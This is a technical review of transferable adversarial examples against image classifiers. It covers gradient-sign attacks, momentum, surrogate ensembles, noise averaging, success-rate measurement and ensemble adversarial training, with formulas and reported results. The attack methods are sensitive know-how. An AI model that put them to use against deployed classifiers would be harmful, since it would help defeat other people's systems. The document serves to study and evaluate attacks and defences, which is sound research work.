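# Ensemble and distributional methods for adversarial examples that transfer to unseen neural networks

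## How adversarial examples transfer, and how transfer is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-studied case, the input is a photograph and the model is an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Changing the pixel values by a few per cent in the right pattern may make the network give a wrong class with high confidence, while a person sees much the same picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) drew attention to the fact that networks with different architectures, trained on different parts of the data, often misclassify the same altered image. Researchers call this transfer. Keeping a network's weights secret therefore does not by itself protect it, since an example made on another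 network may work just as well.

An adversarial example made on one network often works less well on another, particularly when the two differ in design. Much of the research on transfer has tried to close that gap by using many networks, gradients or perturbations where early attacks used one. Reported success rates have risen a great deal, but it is harder to say why. A method may do better because it models a probability distribution, or only because it averages more, uses more computation or is compared with a weak baseline. Telling these explanations apart requires care about what a success rate measures.

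The attacker makes the adversarial example on a surrogate model. Its weights are available, so the attacker can compute gradients, which give the effect of each pixel on the network's error. The example is then tested on the target model, which the attacker does not see while making it. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, whereas a targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong class, called the target class. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) defines a setting in which the attacker knows nothing about the target model and cannot send it inputs. This setting is pure transfer. Query-based attacks do send inputs to the target model and learn from its scores or from its final label alone. They solve a different and usually easier problem, so their success rates are not directly comparable with those of pure transfer attacks.

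### The basic attacks

Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label, $f$ for the classifier and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier puts less probability on $y$. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the budget, usually 16 or 8 on a scale of 255. A targeted attack minimises the loss for the chosen class $y^*$ instead. In a transfer attack, $f$ is the surrogate. The target model is not part of the optimisation problem, so even a perfect solution is not guaranteed to fool it.

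The simplest solution takes one step. Goodfellow and his co-authors reasoned from a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of the pixel values. A perturbation changes that output by $w \cdot \delta$, and the largest increase the budget allows comes from moving every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight. With $d$ pixel values and weights of average size $m$, the output moves by $\epsilon m d$. The budget stays the same however large the image is, but the effect grows with $d$, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 values. Many tiny changes add up. For a deep network they put the gradient of the loss in place of the weights, which gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

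$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

The FGSM perturbation is exactly the worst one within the budget for logistic regression, but it is only an approximation for deep networks, and perhaps a poorer one than the original argument suggested. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found in tests that images and their FGSM versions lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The attack still works, but its success is weak evidence for the linear explanation.

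If one long step overshoots a curved surface, short steps ought to follow it better. The iterated attack, I-FGSM, which goes back to *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), recomputes the gradient at each of $T$ steps and clips the result back into the budget:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\big)\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x,$$

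where the step size $\alpha$ is often $\epsilon/T$. The momentum form, MI-FGSM, comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It steps along an accumulated gradient:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})\}, \qquad g_0 = 0.$$

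The division evens out differences in gradient size between steps. When the decay factor $\mu$ is 0, the method reduces to I-FGSM. At the usual setting of $\mu = 1$, $g$ is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far. A targeted attack uses the loss for $y^*$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

### Overfitting to one network

A better optimiser gives a better attack on the surrogate, but that attack can transfer less well. Dong and colleagues made examples on Inception v3, a CNN (a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image), using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 classes. With $\epsilon = 16$ and ten steps for the iterative methods, FGSM succeeded on Inception v3 72.3% of the time and I-FGSM 100%. On the unseen Inception v4, FGSM succeeded 28.2% of the time and I-FGSM 22.8%, and I-FGSM transferred worse the more steps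 it took. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had already reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that multi-step attacks transfer somewhat less well than single-step ones. MI-FGSM largely avoided this trade-off, succeeding 100% of the time on the surrogate and 48.8% on Inception v4.

Dong and colleagues explained this by comparing making an adversarial example to training a model, an analogy that much of the later work relies on. The pixels of $\delta$ are the parameters, the surrogates are the training set, and unseen networks are the test set. An attack on one surrogate fits hundreds of thousands of parameters to a single training example, so it should be expected to overfit. On this view, FGSM underfits. The analogy also suggests remedies, because the usual cures for overfitting (more data, augmented data and steadier optimisation) all have counterparts in adversarial attacks.

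A short calculation shows how the overfitting could come about. Suppose the surrogate's loss is roughly quadratic near the image, with gradient $g$ and a matrix $H$ of second derivatives, and suppose the attacker takes plain gradient steps without the sign. The change made at step $t$ is then

$$\Delta_t = \alpha\,(I + \alpha H)^{t-1} g,$$

a result derived in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022). In a direction where the loss has curvature $\lambda$, the factor in front of the gradient is $(1+\alpha\lambda)^{t-1}$. Where the surrogate's loss curves upward, the steps keep growing, so a long attack spends more and more of its perturbation on the directions in which this particular network curves most sharply. Another network may share the gradient but not the curvature.

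The evidence fits the analogy only in part. One review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), gives the general rule that stronger attacks typically transfer less, but Wu and colleagues had by then found that the iterated attack transferred better than the one-step attack (FGSM) in most of the pairs they tried. The result seems to depend on how similar the two models are. From VGG-13 to VGG-16, two depths of one CNN design, the iterated attack succeeded 90.7% of the time, against 58.8% for FGSM. From VGG-13 to DenseNet-121, a CNN of another design, it did slightly worse than FGSM, at 15.9% against 19.1%. This effect of similarity fits the analogy, because fitting the training set closely helps more on a test case that resembles it.

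Step size may account for some of the remaining disagreement. Wu's group took five steps of 5 within a budget of 15, so a pixel could reverse once and still reach the limit. With $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, as in Dong's experiments, a pixel reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. Over ten steps, a pixel that goes up six times and down four ends at a fifth of the budget. FGSM moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full budget. Attacks with the same $\epsilon$ can therefore differ considerably in the total size of the perturbation, measured by the $L_2$ norm (the square root of the summed squared changes), and some of what looks like better generalisation may only reflect a larger perturbation. Dong and colleagues noted that steadier directions increase this norm and that this may help transfer. *Measuring the Transferability of $\ell_\infty$ Attacks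 by the $\ell_2$ Norm* (2021) examines the problem using seven attacks whose optimisers lead to clearly different $L_2$ distances.

### Where plurality can enter

If the trouble is a training set of one, the cure is to fit $\delta$ to many cases. Most versions of this idea fit one formula:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\,\tau,\,u}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(\tau(x+\delta+u)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

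Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over whatever the attack varies. An ensemble attack, a method in use by 2017, varies the weights $\theta$ by using $N$ surrogate networks together. In *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), the surrogates are samples from a posterior, the probability distribution over a network's weights given the training data, and the unseen target is treated as another sample from it. An attack can also vary the copy of the image through a transformation $\tau$ that resizes or shifts it, or add small random offsets $u$ to the current example and average the gradients at the $n$ resulting points.

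A distributional attack replaces the single $\delta$ with a probability distribution over perturbations and can draw many from it. *Strong Transferable Adversarial Attacks via Ensembled Asymptotically Normal Distribution Learning* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such attack, MultiANDA, which uses Gaussian distributions from $K$ repeated runs. The user can take the mean of these distributions or sample from them.

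An attack with $N$ surrogates, $n$ samples per step, $T$ steps and $K$ runs needs up to $N \times n \times T \times K$ gradient calculations, while MI-FGSM on one surrogate needs $T$. With one surrogate and one run, ten steps of twenty samples each take 200 gradients, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM. An average of twenty noisy gradients is also steadier than a single one, whatever distribution the samples come from. A comparison with plain MI-FGSM therefore cannot show that the distribution mattered. Showing that requires a baseline that averages the same number of gradients but draws them in a cruder way.

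### The success rate and its floor

The usual measure is the attack success rate. For $M$ images and an untargeted attack,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta_i) \ne y_i\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the target's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a targeted attack the bracket counts 1 only when the answer is the chosen class.

Classifiers also make mistakes on clean images, so an attack that does nothing can still have a high untargeted success rate. If every $\delta_i$ is zero, the rate equals the target's clean error. For example, *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes CLIP as a family of models that learn from pairs of images and texts collected from the web. CLIP can classify ImageNet photographs without training on their labels. Fang and colleagues reported a clean error of 26.3% for CLIP, and the attacks they tried on it scored between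 36.8% and 53.0%.

The attack success rate (ASR) can be roughly corrected for the target's clean error $e$ by assuming that perturbations never turn a wrong answer into a right one. The success rate on the images that the target originally classified correctly is then $(\text{ASR} - e)/(1 - e)$. If the attacked images have the same clean error as ImageNet as a whole, 53.0% becomes about 36% and 36.8% becomes about 14%. Counting clean errors as successes inflates every attack's success rate and makes the differences between attacks look smaller. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MultiANDA's 53.0% is a quarter higher than the 42.3% of an older attack, VMI-FGSM, but after the correction it is about two-thirds higher.

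Counting clean errors as attack successes inflates transfer rates most on robust models, because training for robustness often lowers clean accuracy. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a survey by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), includes a target that was adversarially trained, meaning trained on adversarial examples. FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM score 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% on it, while on a target protected by a denoising filter they range from 5.9% to 17.9%. Since the rate on the adversarially trained model hardly changes with the attack, it is probably mostly clean error, though only the model's error rate on the unmodified images could confirm this. The targeted results also suggest it. Nearly every targeted attack in the survey scores below 1% on that model, and clean error adds almost nothing to a targeted rate, because an ordinary mistake seldom lands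 on the one class the attacker chose out of a thousand.

The clean solution is to test only on images that every network in the experiment classifies correctly, as Dong's and Wu's groups both did. An attack that does nothing then has a success rate of zero. The drawback is that only images that are easy for all the networks remain, and adding one weak network shrinks the test set for all of them.

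### What "unseen" can mean

When a paper reports success on "unseen architectures", the unseen model may be anything from a deeper version of the surrogate to a model with a different design and different training data. We can use the supplement to the MultiANDA paper to compare target models under the same attack. The figures below are for VMI-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and $\epsilon = 16$. VMI-FGSM is a version of MI-FGSM that corrects each gradient using the gradients at 20 nearby points.

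| Relation to the surrogate | Target model | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same design, deeper | ResNet-152 | 93.4 |
| Another CNN | Inception v3 | 75.3 |
| Another CNN, defended | Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training | 31.3 |
| Vision transformer | ViT-L/16 | 23.2 |
| Model trained on other data | CLIP | 42.3 (clean error 26.3) |

The defence in the third row, from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), trains a network on adversarial examples made on other networks as well as on itself. The vision transformer in the fourth row replaces convolution with attention, an operation that relates patches of the image to one another wherever they are. Subtracting CLIP's floor of clean errors leaves about 22%, roughly the same as the transformer's figure without that correction. Before the subtraction, CLIP looks like the easier target.

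These categories are not strictly ordered by how hard they are to attack. The same attack fooled PiT-B, also a transformer, 34.3% of the time, more often than it fooled the defended CNN in the table. Transfer also depends on direction. Wu and colleagues found that examples made iteratively on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, while those made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. An average over "unseen" models therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers picked and which network they started from. The comparison with a training set and a test set is weakest here, because researchers don't draw networks at random from a population.

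In most of these experiments, the surrogate and the target were also trained on the same ImageNet images. Fang and colleagues concede that this is an ideal setting, one that a real attacker would rarely have unless the target were a general-purpose ImageNet classifier.

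## 2013 to 2018: attacking several networks at once

Researchers first noticed transfer while studying networks one at a time. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and looked for the smallest perturbation that would make a network misclassify each digit. Perturbations made on one network gave a smaller network an error rate of 20.3% on images it had learned to classify perfectly, while stronger random noise caused no errors. The researchers also split the training images in half and trained a network on each half. Examples made on one of these networks raised the other's error only to 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. Enlarging the perturbations from an average of 0.062 to 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, raised the error to 43%, against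 2.7% for noise of that size.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples transfer because perturbations line up with a model's weights and different models learn similar functions. They found transfer even between an ordinary MNIST network and an adversarially trained one. Examples made on the ordinary network caused a 19.6% error rate on the trained one, and the rate in the other direction was 40.9%. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested transfer between different kinds of learning algorithm, such as neural networks and decision trees, and attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They trained their surrogates on labels from the target, so the attacks did not rely on transfer alone.

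All the results from these years are dated. The attacks were tested on digit classifiers and early ImageNet CNNs, not vision transformers, and newer attacks outperform them. But the ensemble attack took its basic form in this period, and one early experiment shows fairly clearly what extra networks add.

### Four surrogates and a fifth network

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, asked whether an attacker could choose which wrong answer an unseen network gives. They used five ImageNet networks: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three ResNets of different depths (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152). They picked 100 photographs that all five classified correctly and gave each a target class far in meaning from the true one.

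Their idea was that an example which fools several networks is more likely to fool another. Write $p_i(y^*\mid x+\delta)$ for the probability that surrogate $i$ gives the target class. The attack averages these probabilities and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, p_i(y^*\mid x+\delta)\Big) + \lambda\, d(x,\,x+\delta),$$

where the weights $w_i$ sum to 1 and $d$ measures the distance from the original image. The untargeted version drives down the averaged probability of the correct class. In the experiments the weights were equal and $\lambda$ was 0, so the optimiser's step size alone governed how far the image moved. The optimiser was Adam, which rescales each gradient by its recent size. Liu's group computed a separate Adam update for each network and added the four updates together, so the networks probably contributed more equally than the formula implies.

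They made adversarial examples on four networks and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each network in turn. The table compares these results with those from the best single surrogate for each target.

| Network left out | Untargeted: best single surrogate (%) | Untargeted: other four together (%) | Targeted: best single surrogate (%) | Targeted: other four together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
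| ResNet-152 | 81 | 100 | 5 | 38 |
| ResNet-101 | 87 | 99 | 2 | 43 |
| ResNet-50 | 83 | 98 | 2 | 46 |
| VGG-16 | 81 | 94 | 2 | 24 |
| GoogLeNet | 95 | 95 | 1 | 11 |

Untargeted attacks transferred easily even from one network. Random noise about as large as the single-surrogate perturbations fooled GoogLeNet on 33% of trials and ResNet-101 on 14%, so some of this transfer did not require an attack. Noise never produced the chosen target class, so the targeted results are more informative.

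The perturbations in both targeted columns are about the same size, with a root mean square of roughly 31 on the 255 scale, so bigger changes cannot explain the difference. Lack of optimisation cannot easily explain it either, since the single-surrogate attacks reached the target class on their own network at least 97% of the time. The difference came from attacking the extra networks as well.

The experiment does not separate the effect of using more networks from the effect of using more varied ones. When the target was a ResNet, the surrogates included two other ResNets, and 38% to 46% of the examples worked. When the target was GoogLeNet, which had no close relative in the ensemble, only 11% worked. The surrogates themselves gave the target class on 63% to 99% of the images, so the attack sometimes failed even on the networks used to create the examples.

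These figures should not be set beside most later ones. A root-mean-square change can never exceed the largest change to any pixel, so a budget of $\epsilon = 16$ caps it at 16. Liu's untargeted ensemble examples averaged about 17, the single-surrogate ones about 23, and the targeted ones about 31. On GoogLeNet, the ensemble's 95% only matched the best single surrogate, VGG-16, but did so with a smaller perturbation. (The paper's text puts the accuracy left by single-surrogate attacks at 12% or more; its own table has 5% for this pair.)

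Using an ensemble did not make targeted one-step attacks transfer well. Targeted examples made in a single gradient step on four surrogates succeeded at most 1% of the time on the network left out, compared with at most 2% on any other network for examples made on one surrogate. Liu's group mapped each network's predictions on a plane through one photograph and found at most 21 of the 1,000 classes there. A straight line from the image will usually miss the attacker's target class, even if its direction is well chosen.

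The group also submitted examples to Clarifai, a commercial image classifier with unknown training data and a different set of labels. The researchers judged that 18% of the targeted examples from an ensemble received a label close to the intended one, compared with 2% of those from VGG-16. This comparison is weaker than the one in the table because the ensemble's perturbations were about 30% larger.

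### Shared and private gradients

Liu and colleagues found that large networks' gradients at the same image were nearly perpendicular, with average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 for the angles between them. Under Goodfellow's explanation, the gradients should point in similar directions, so they concluded that the explanation failed on ImageNet. Yet the boundaries around the correct class lined up well across the five networks. When two networks both misclassified an example made on VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, out of 999 possible wrong labels.

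A small agreement between gradients may be enough. Unrelated directions would have an average cosine of zero, and an ensemble can amplify whatever the networks have in common. To see how, suppose each network's gradient is a shared part $s$ of length 1 plus a private part $r_i$ of length 2. The private parts are independent, which in a space with so many dimensions makes them almost perpendicular to $s$ and to one another. The attacker averages $N$ surrogate gradients:

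$$\bar g = s + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i, \qquad \|\bar g\| = \sqrt{1+\frac{4}{N}} .$$

Averaging leaves the shared part alone and shrinks the private remainder from length 2 to $2/\sqrt{N}$. Now take a perturbation of length 1 along $\bar g$. To first order, the loss of an unseen network rises by the component of its gradient in that direction. Only $s$ contributes, so the gain is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4/N}} .$$

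The average gain on the surrogates is $\sqrt{1+4/N}$, because each surrogate's private part is still present in $\bar g$. As $N$ grows, the attack gets worse on the surrogates and better on the unseen network, much as more training data reduces overfitting.

Suppose next that half the private variance is common to all CNNs. Each CNN's gradient then has a shared part of squared length 1, a CNN part of squared length 2 and a part of its own, also of squared length 2. Adding CNNs averages away their individual parts but leaves the CNN part intact. A vision transformer that lacks the CNN part gains only

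$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3+2/N}},$$

which can never pass $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.577.

| Surrogates $N$ | Average gain on surrogates, no family part | Gain on an unseen network, no family part | Gain on a transformer when all surrogates are CNNs with a common part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.236 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| 4 | 1.414 | 0.707 | 0.535 |
| 16 | 1.118 | 0.894 | 0.566 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 0.577 |

Going from four CNNs to sixteen adds 0.187 in the simple case but only 0.031 across the family boundary. Mixing families works better. If the transformers have a common part of the same size, one CNN and one transformer give a gain of 0.577 on a network from a third family, which is as much as an unlimited number of CNNs would give.

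The lengths in the example imply a cosine of 0.2 between two networks' gradients, five to twenty times what Liu's group measured. A cosine of 0.02 would mean a private part with 49 times the squared length of the shared part. Using four surrogates instead of one would then almost double the gain, from 0.141 to 0.275, and the ensemble would need dozens of networks before returns fell off sharply. The very large ensembles that researchers built from 2024 could therefore still benefit from their size. The measured cosines also hint at family parts within the CNNs, since pairs of ResNets averaged 0.03 to 0.04, while pairs of GoogLeNet and a ResNet averaged 0.01.

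The calculation covers one small step under a limit on the perturbation's total length. Real attacks take many steps under a limit on the change to each pixel, and a higher loss does not always change the label. Still, the calculation uses only averaging to explain why attacking an ensemble helps and why it works less well across families of networks.

### Averaging probabilities, logits or losses

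The example averages gradients, but an attacker can combine networks at three points. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The loss is the negative logarithm of one of those probabilities. The attacker can average the logits, the probabilities or the losses, and the choice determines how much each surrogate influences the next step.

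Let $p_i$ be the probability that surrogate $i$ gives to the class that matters, meaning the target class in a targeted attack and the correct class in an untargeted one. With $L_i = -\log p_i$ and equal weights, the gradients of the averaged loss and of the averaged probability are

$$\nabla L_{\text{loss}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla L_i, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{prob}} = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla L_i .$$

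Averaging probabilities therefore multiplies each network's gradient by its share of the total probability. With averaged logits, let $q_c$ be the probability of class $c$ that softmax gives for the averaged logits, let $z_{i,c}$ be the logit of class $c$ in network $i$, and let $k$ be the class that matters. The gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{logit}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_c \big(q_c - \mathbb{1}[c=k]\big)\,\nabla z_{i,c}.$$

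The formula for averaged losses is the same except that each network's own probability $p_{i,c}$ takes the place of the common $q_c$.

For example, suppose there are two classes and two surrogates, and network A gives the relevant class a probability of 0.9 while network B gives it 0.01. The gradient of $L_i$ contains a factor $1-p_i$, which is 0.1 for A and 0.99 for B. Averaging the losses therefore gives B about ten times as much weight as A. Averaging the probabilities instead gives A about nine times as much weight as B, and averaging the logits weights the two equally.

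Which behaviour is useful depends on the attacker's goal. In a targeted attack, A already gives the wrong answer the attacker wants and B does not, so the attacker should work on B, as averaged losses do. In an untargeted attack, A is still right and B is already fooled, so the attacker should work on A. Averaged probabilities are better for this, because averaged losses can keep rising simply as B becomes more wrong.

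The early evidence fits this account. Dong and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on three of four networks and tested on the fourth. These are the results for MI-FGSM, their momentum attack, with $\epsilon = 16$:

| Network left out | Best single surrogate (%) | Three, losses averaged (%) | Three, probabilities averaged (%) | Three, logits averaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 87.9 |
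| Inception v4 | 62.1 | 72.5 | 77.4 | 81.2 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 54.9 | 70.8 | 73.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 50.6 | 65.2 | 67.0 | 69.6 |

Averaged probabilities beat averaged losses on every target, and averaged logits beat both. For targeted attacks, a team called FatFingers found the opposite order for probabilities and losses, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. The team justified its choice with Jensen's inequality:

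$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i\Big) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p_i .$$

A targeted attack minimises the loss, so lowering the right-hand side also limits the left-hand side. This guarantee doesn't extend to an untargeted attack, which maximises the loss, because the left-hand side need not rise when its upper bound does.

Using several networks mattered more than how they were combined. The weakest combination rule in the table beat the best single surrogate by 10 to 16 points, and the strongest rule added another 4 to 9. Momentum had a larger effect than either, since the logit ensemble scored 16 to 26 points lower without it. The ensemble used 30 gradients, compared with 10 for a single surrogate, but Dong's group had found that taking more steps on one network made I-FGSM transfer worse and left MI-FGSM's transfer roughly unchanged.

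### The NIPS 2017 competition

In 2017, Google Brain ran a competition between attacks and defences at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images and gave the results to every defence. Attackers could not query the defences. The budget for each batch of 100 images was chosen at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16, and each batch had to be finished within 500 seconds.

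Dong's team won both attack tracks with MI-FGSM. Its untargeted entry took ten steps and averaged the logits of eight networks, four of which had some form of adversarial training. It fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for FGSM, the organisers' best baseline.

The victory is weak evidence that averaging logits or using momentum works better than other good methods. The runner-up, Sangxia Huang, averaged losses over seven networks, applied small random distortions to the image before computing each gradient, and scored 77.7%. Against the defence that resisted it best, Huang's attack succeeded 34.1% of the time, while the winner's fell to 13.6%. Running time did not determine the ranking, since the fourth-placed attack scored 76.9% with a median of 76 seconds per batch, compared with 423 for the winner.

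The targeted track's results need even more careful interpretation. The winning entry hit the target class 40.2% of the time, although the team had seen no targeted transfer in its own tests. It attacked a handful of widely used networks directly because it expected defenders to build on them, and many did. The 40.2% therefore partly reflects how many entrants started from the same public models, and every targeted attack scored zero against at least one defence. Liu's group had seen targeted transfer of 11% to 46%, but with perturbations about twice as large as the competition's highest budget allowed, which probably explains much of the disagreement between the two teams' findings.

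*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) rebuilds the top three defences and three baseline networks from the competition, and reports an average success rate of 73.0% for its own attack, compared with 66.4% for the winning attack. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) still uses MI-FGSM as a baseline, and reports that a modified version outperforms it.

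### Ensemble adversarial training

Defenders also began using several networks at once. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* exposed a flaw in ordinary adversarial training. The network being trained also generates its own adversarial examples, so it can lower its loss by distorting its gradients until one-step attacks no longer find examples that fool it. An Inception v3 network trained this way misclassified 26.6% of one-step examples made on itself but 36.3% of those made on an undefended Inception v4. Adding a small random step before the gradient step raised its error on its own examples to 64.8%. The network had learned to produce weak attacks and was not robust to strong ones.

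To prevent this, Tramèr and his co-authors replaced half the images in each batch with one-step adversarial examples. They made these on a randomly chosen network, either the one being trained or one of two or three others whose weights stayed fixed. They then attacked the trained network with adversarial examples made by five methods on three networks not used in training.

An undefended Inception-ResNet v2 had an error rate of 44.4% under the worst of these transferred attacks. Ordinary adversarial training reduced this to 34.5%, and ensemble adversarial training to 27.0%. The ensemble-trained network misclassified 20.2% of clean images, so the attack added only 6.8 percentage points to its error rate.

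The cause of the improvement matters for every method that credits its success to using several networks. Inception v3 had a worst-case error of 34.0% when it trained with two fixed networks and 33.4% with three, a difference that was not statistically significant. Tramèr's group concluded that the main benefit came from generating the adversarial examples on networks other than the one being trained, and that a greater variety of examples added only a little. A single outside network might have produced most of the improvement, though they did not test that on ImageNet.

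The defence did not protect against an attacker who had the network's weights and either took several steps or started with a random step. The theory behind it predicted robustness only to future attacks that are not much stronger, on average, than those used in training. In the paper's tests, however, an ensemble attack was no more effective, as examples made on all three outside networks together transferred no better than examples made on each alone.

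Dong and colleagues had more success with an ensemble that included defended networks. With six surrogates and 20 steps, MI-FGSM fooled the three networks with ensemble adversarial training 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% of the time, compared with 26.1%, 21.7% and 15.7% for the best single undefended surrogates in ten steps. For each of these targets, the six surrogates included the other two defended networks. In terms of the gradient example, the gradients of undefended networks may share a part that defensive training removes. If so, adding more undefended networks would not help against a defended target, but adding surrogates with the same training as the target would. The comparison changed the number of surrogates, their training and the number of steps together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

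Tramèr's Inception-ResNet v2 won the competition's first development round by classifying 95.3% of the adversarial images correctly, and the team then published its weights. By the final round, its accuracy was 77.3% on average and 1.9% against the worst attack. The winning defence, described in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), put filters in front of four networks, two of which had ensemble adversarial training. The filters were trained to remove perturbations, mostly using examples made on ensembles. This defence averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% against its worst attack. The highest worst-case accuracy of any defence was 53.6%, achieved by an entry that randomly perturbed each image before passing it to Tramèr's published network.

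Attackers then explicitly targeted these defences, for instance in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019). Tramèr and his co-authors eventually amended the abstract of *Ensemble Adversarial Training* to acknowledge that more elaborate transfer attacks could significantly reduce their models' accuracy.

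## From 2018: sampling gradients and learning distributions of perturbations

The early ensembles needed several trained networks. From 2018, researchers also sought variety with a single surrogate by adding randomness to the attack. They used it in two ways, which are easy to confuse because papers describe both in terms of distributions. Some attacks sample random points near the current image only to compute a better gradient, then discard the points and produce one perturbation. Distributional attacks instead produce a distribution of perturbations that the user can sample from later.

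### Averaging the gradient over noise

Wu and colleagues suspected that part of a network's gradient is noise. Two accurate networks ought to agree on the broad shape of the loss, they reasoned, but each has small ripples of its own, and following the surrogate's ripples gains nothing on the target. Their remedy was to average the gradient over Gaussian noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\sigma$:

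$$G_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\nabla_x L(f(x+\xi),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f(x+\xi_i),y).$$

This is the gradient of a smoothed loss, $L_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_\xi[L(f(x+\xi),y)]$. The rest of the attack is I-FGSM. The noise is large, with $\sigma$ set to 15 on the 0–255 scale, the same as the perturbation budget in most of the ImageNet tests.

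Two checks support the idea about ripples. Across 5,000 images, the cosine similarity between the surrogate's averaged gradient and the target's gradient rose steadily with the number of samples. For one photograph, Wu's group also split ResNet-34's gradient into the part along its local average and the remainder. A small step along either part fooled ResNet-34. A small step along the average also fooled DenseNet-121, but even a large step along the remainder did not.

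Their main experiment is better controlled than most in this literature, because both attacks used 100 gradients. The plain attack took 100 steps of 1, and the averaged attack took five steps of 5 with 20 samples each. Averaging raised the success rate from 24.1% to 49.2% from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121, and from 62.2% to 82.2% in the other direction. In the same group's earlier test, which drew its images separately, five plain steps had scored only 15.9% and 58.7% on these pairs. The 100-step attack was therefore, if anything, the stronger baseline, so the gap is probably not due to its overfitting to one network. Averaging over 20 samples improved transfer more than taking 95 more plain steps did.

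Averaging helps only if the surrogate's gradient has something in common with the target's. Examples made on LeNet, an old network with 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (a collection of small images in ten classes), fooled ResNet-20 30.8% of the time without averaging and 31.7% with it. The best noise width, $\sigma$, was about 15 for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161. Too little noise leaves small fluctuations in the loss, and too much blurs the loss until it is no longer useful.

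Noise and extra networks seem to remove different errors. Averaging over noise doesn't remove a feature specific to one network if that feature is smooth on the scale of the noise, however many samples the attack takes, but adding a second network may cancel it. Wu's group attacked an ensemble of three ResNets and tested the resulting images on DenseNet-121. Averaging over noise raised the share of images whose correct label dropped out of the target's top five predictions from 43.0% to 75.5%, with 200 gradients per surrogate in both cases.

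### Resizing, shifting and scaling

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) had already given a general method for varying the image, in order to make objects that stay adversarial when photographed from different angles. The method, expectation over transformation, varies only the transformation $\tau$ and maximises $\mathbb{E}_{\tau}[L(f(\tau(x+\delta)),y)]$. The attacker differentiates through each sampled $\tau$ and averages the gradients. Wu's group noted that adding Gaussian noise is a special case.

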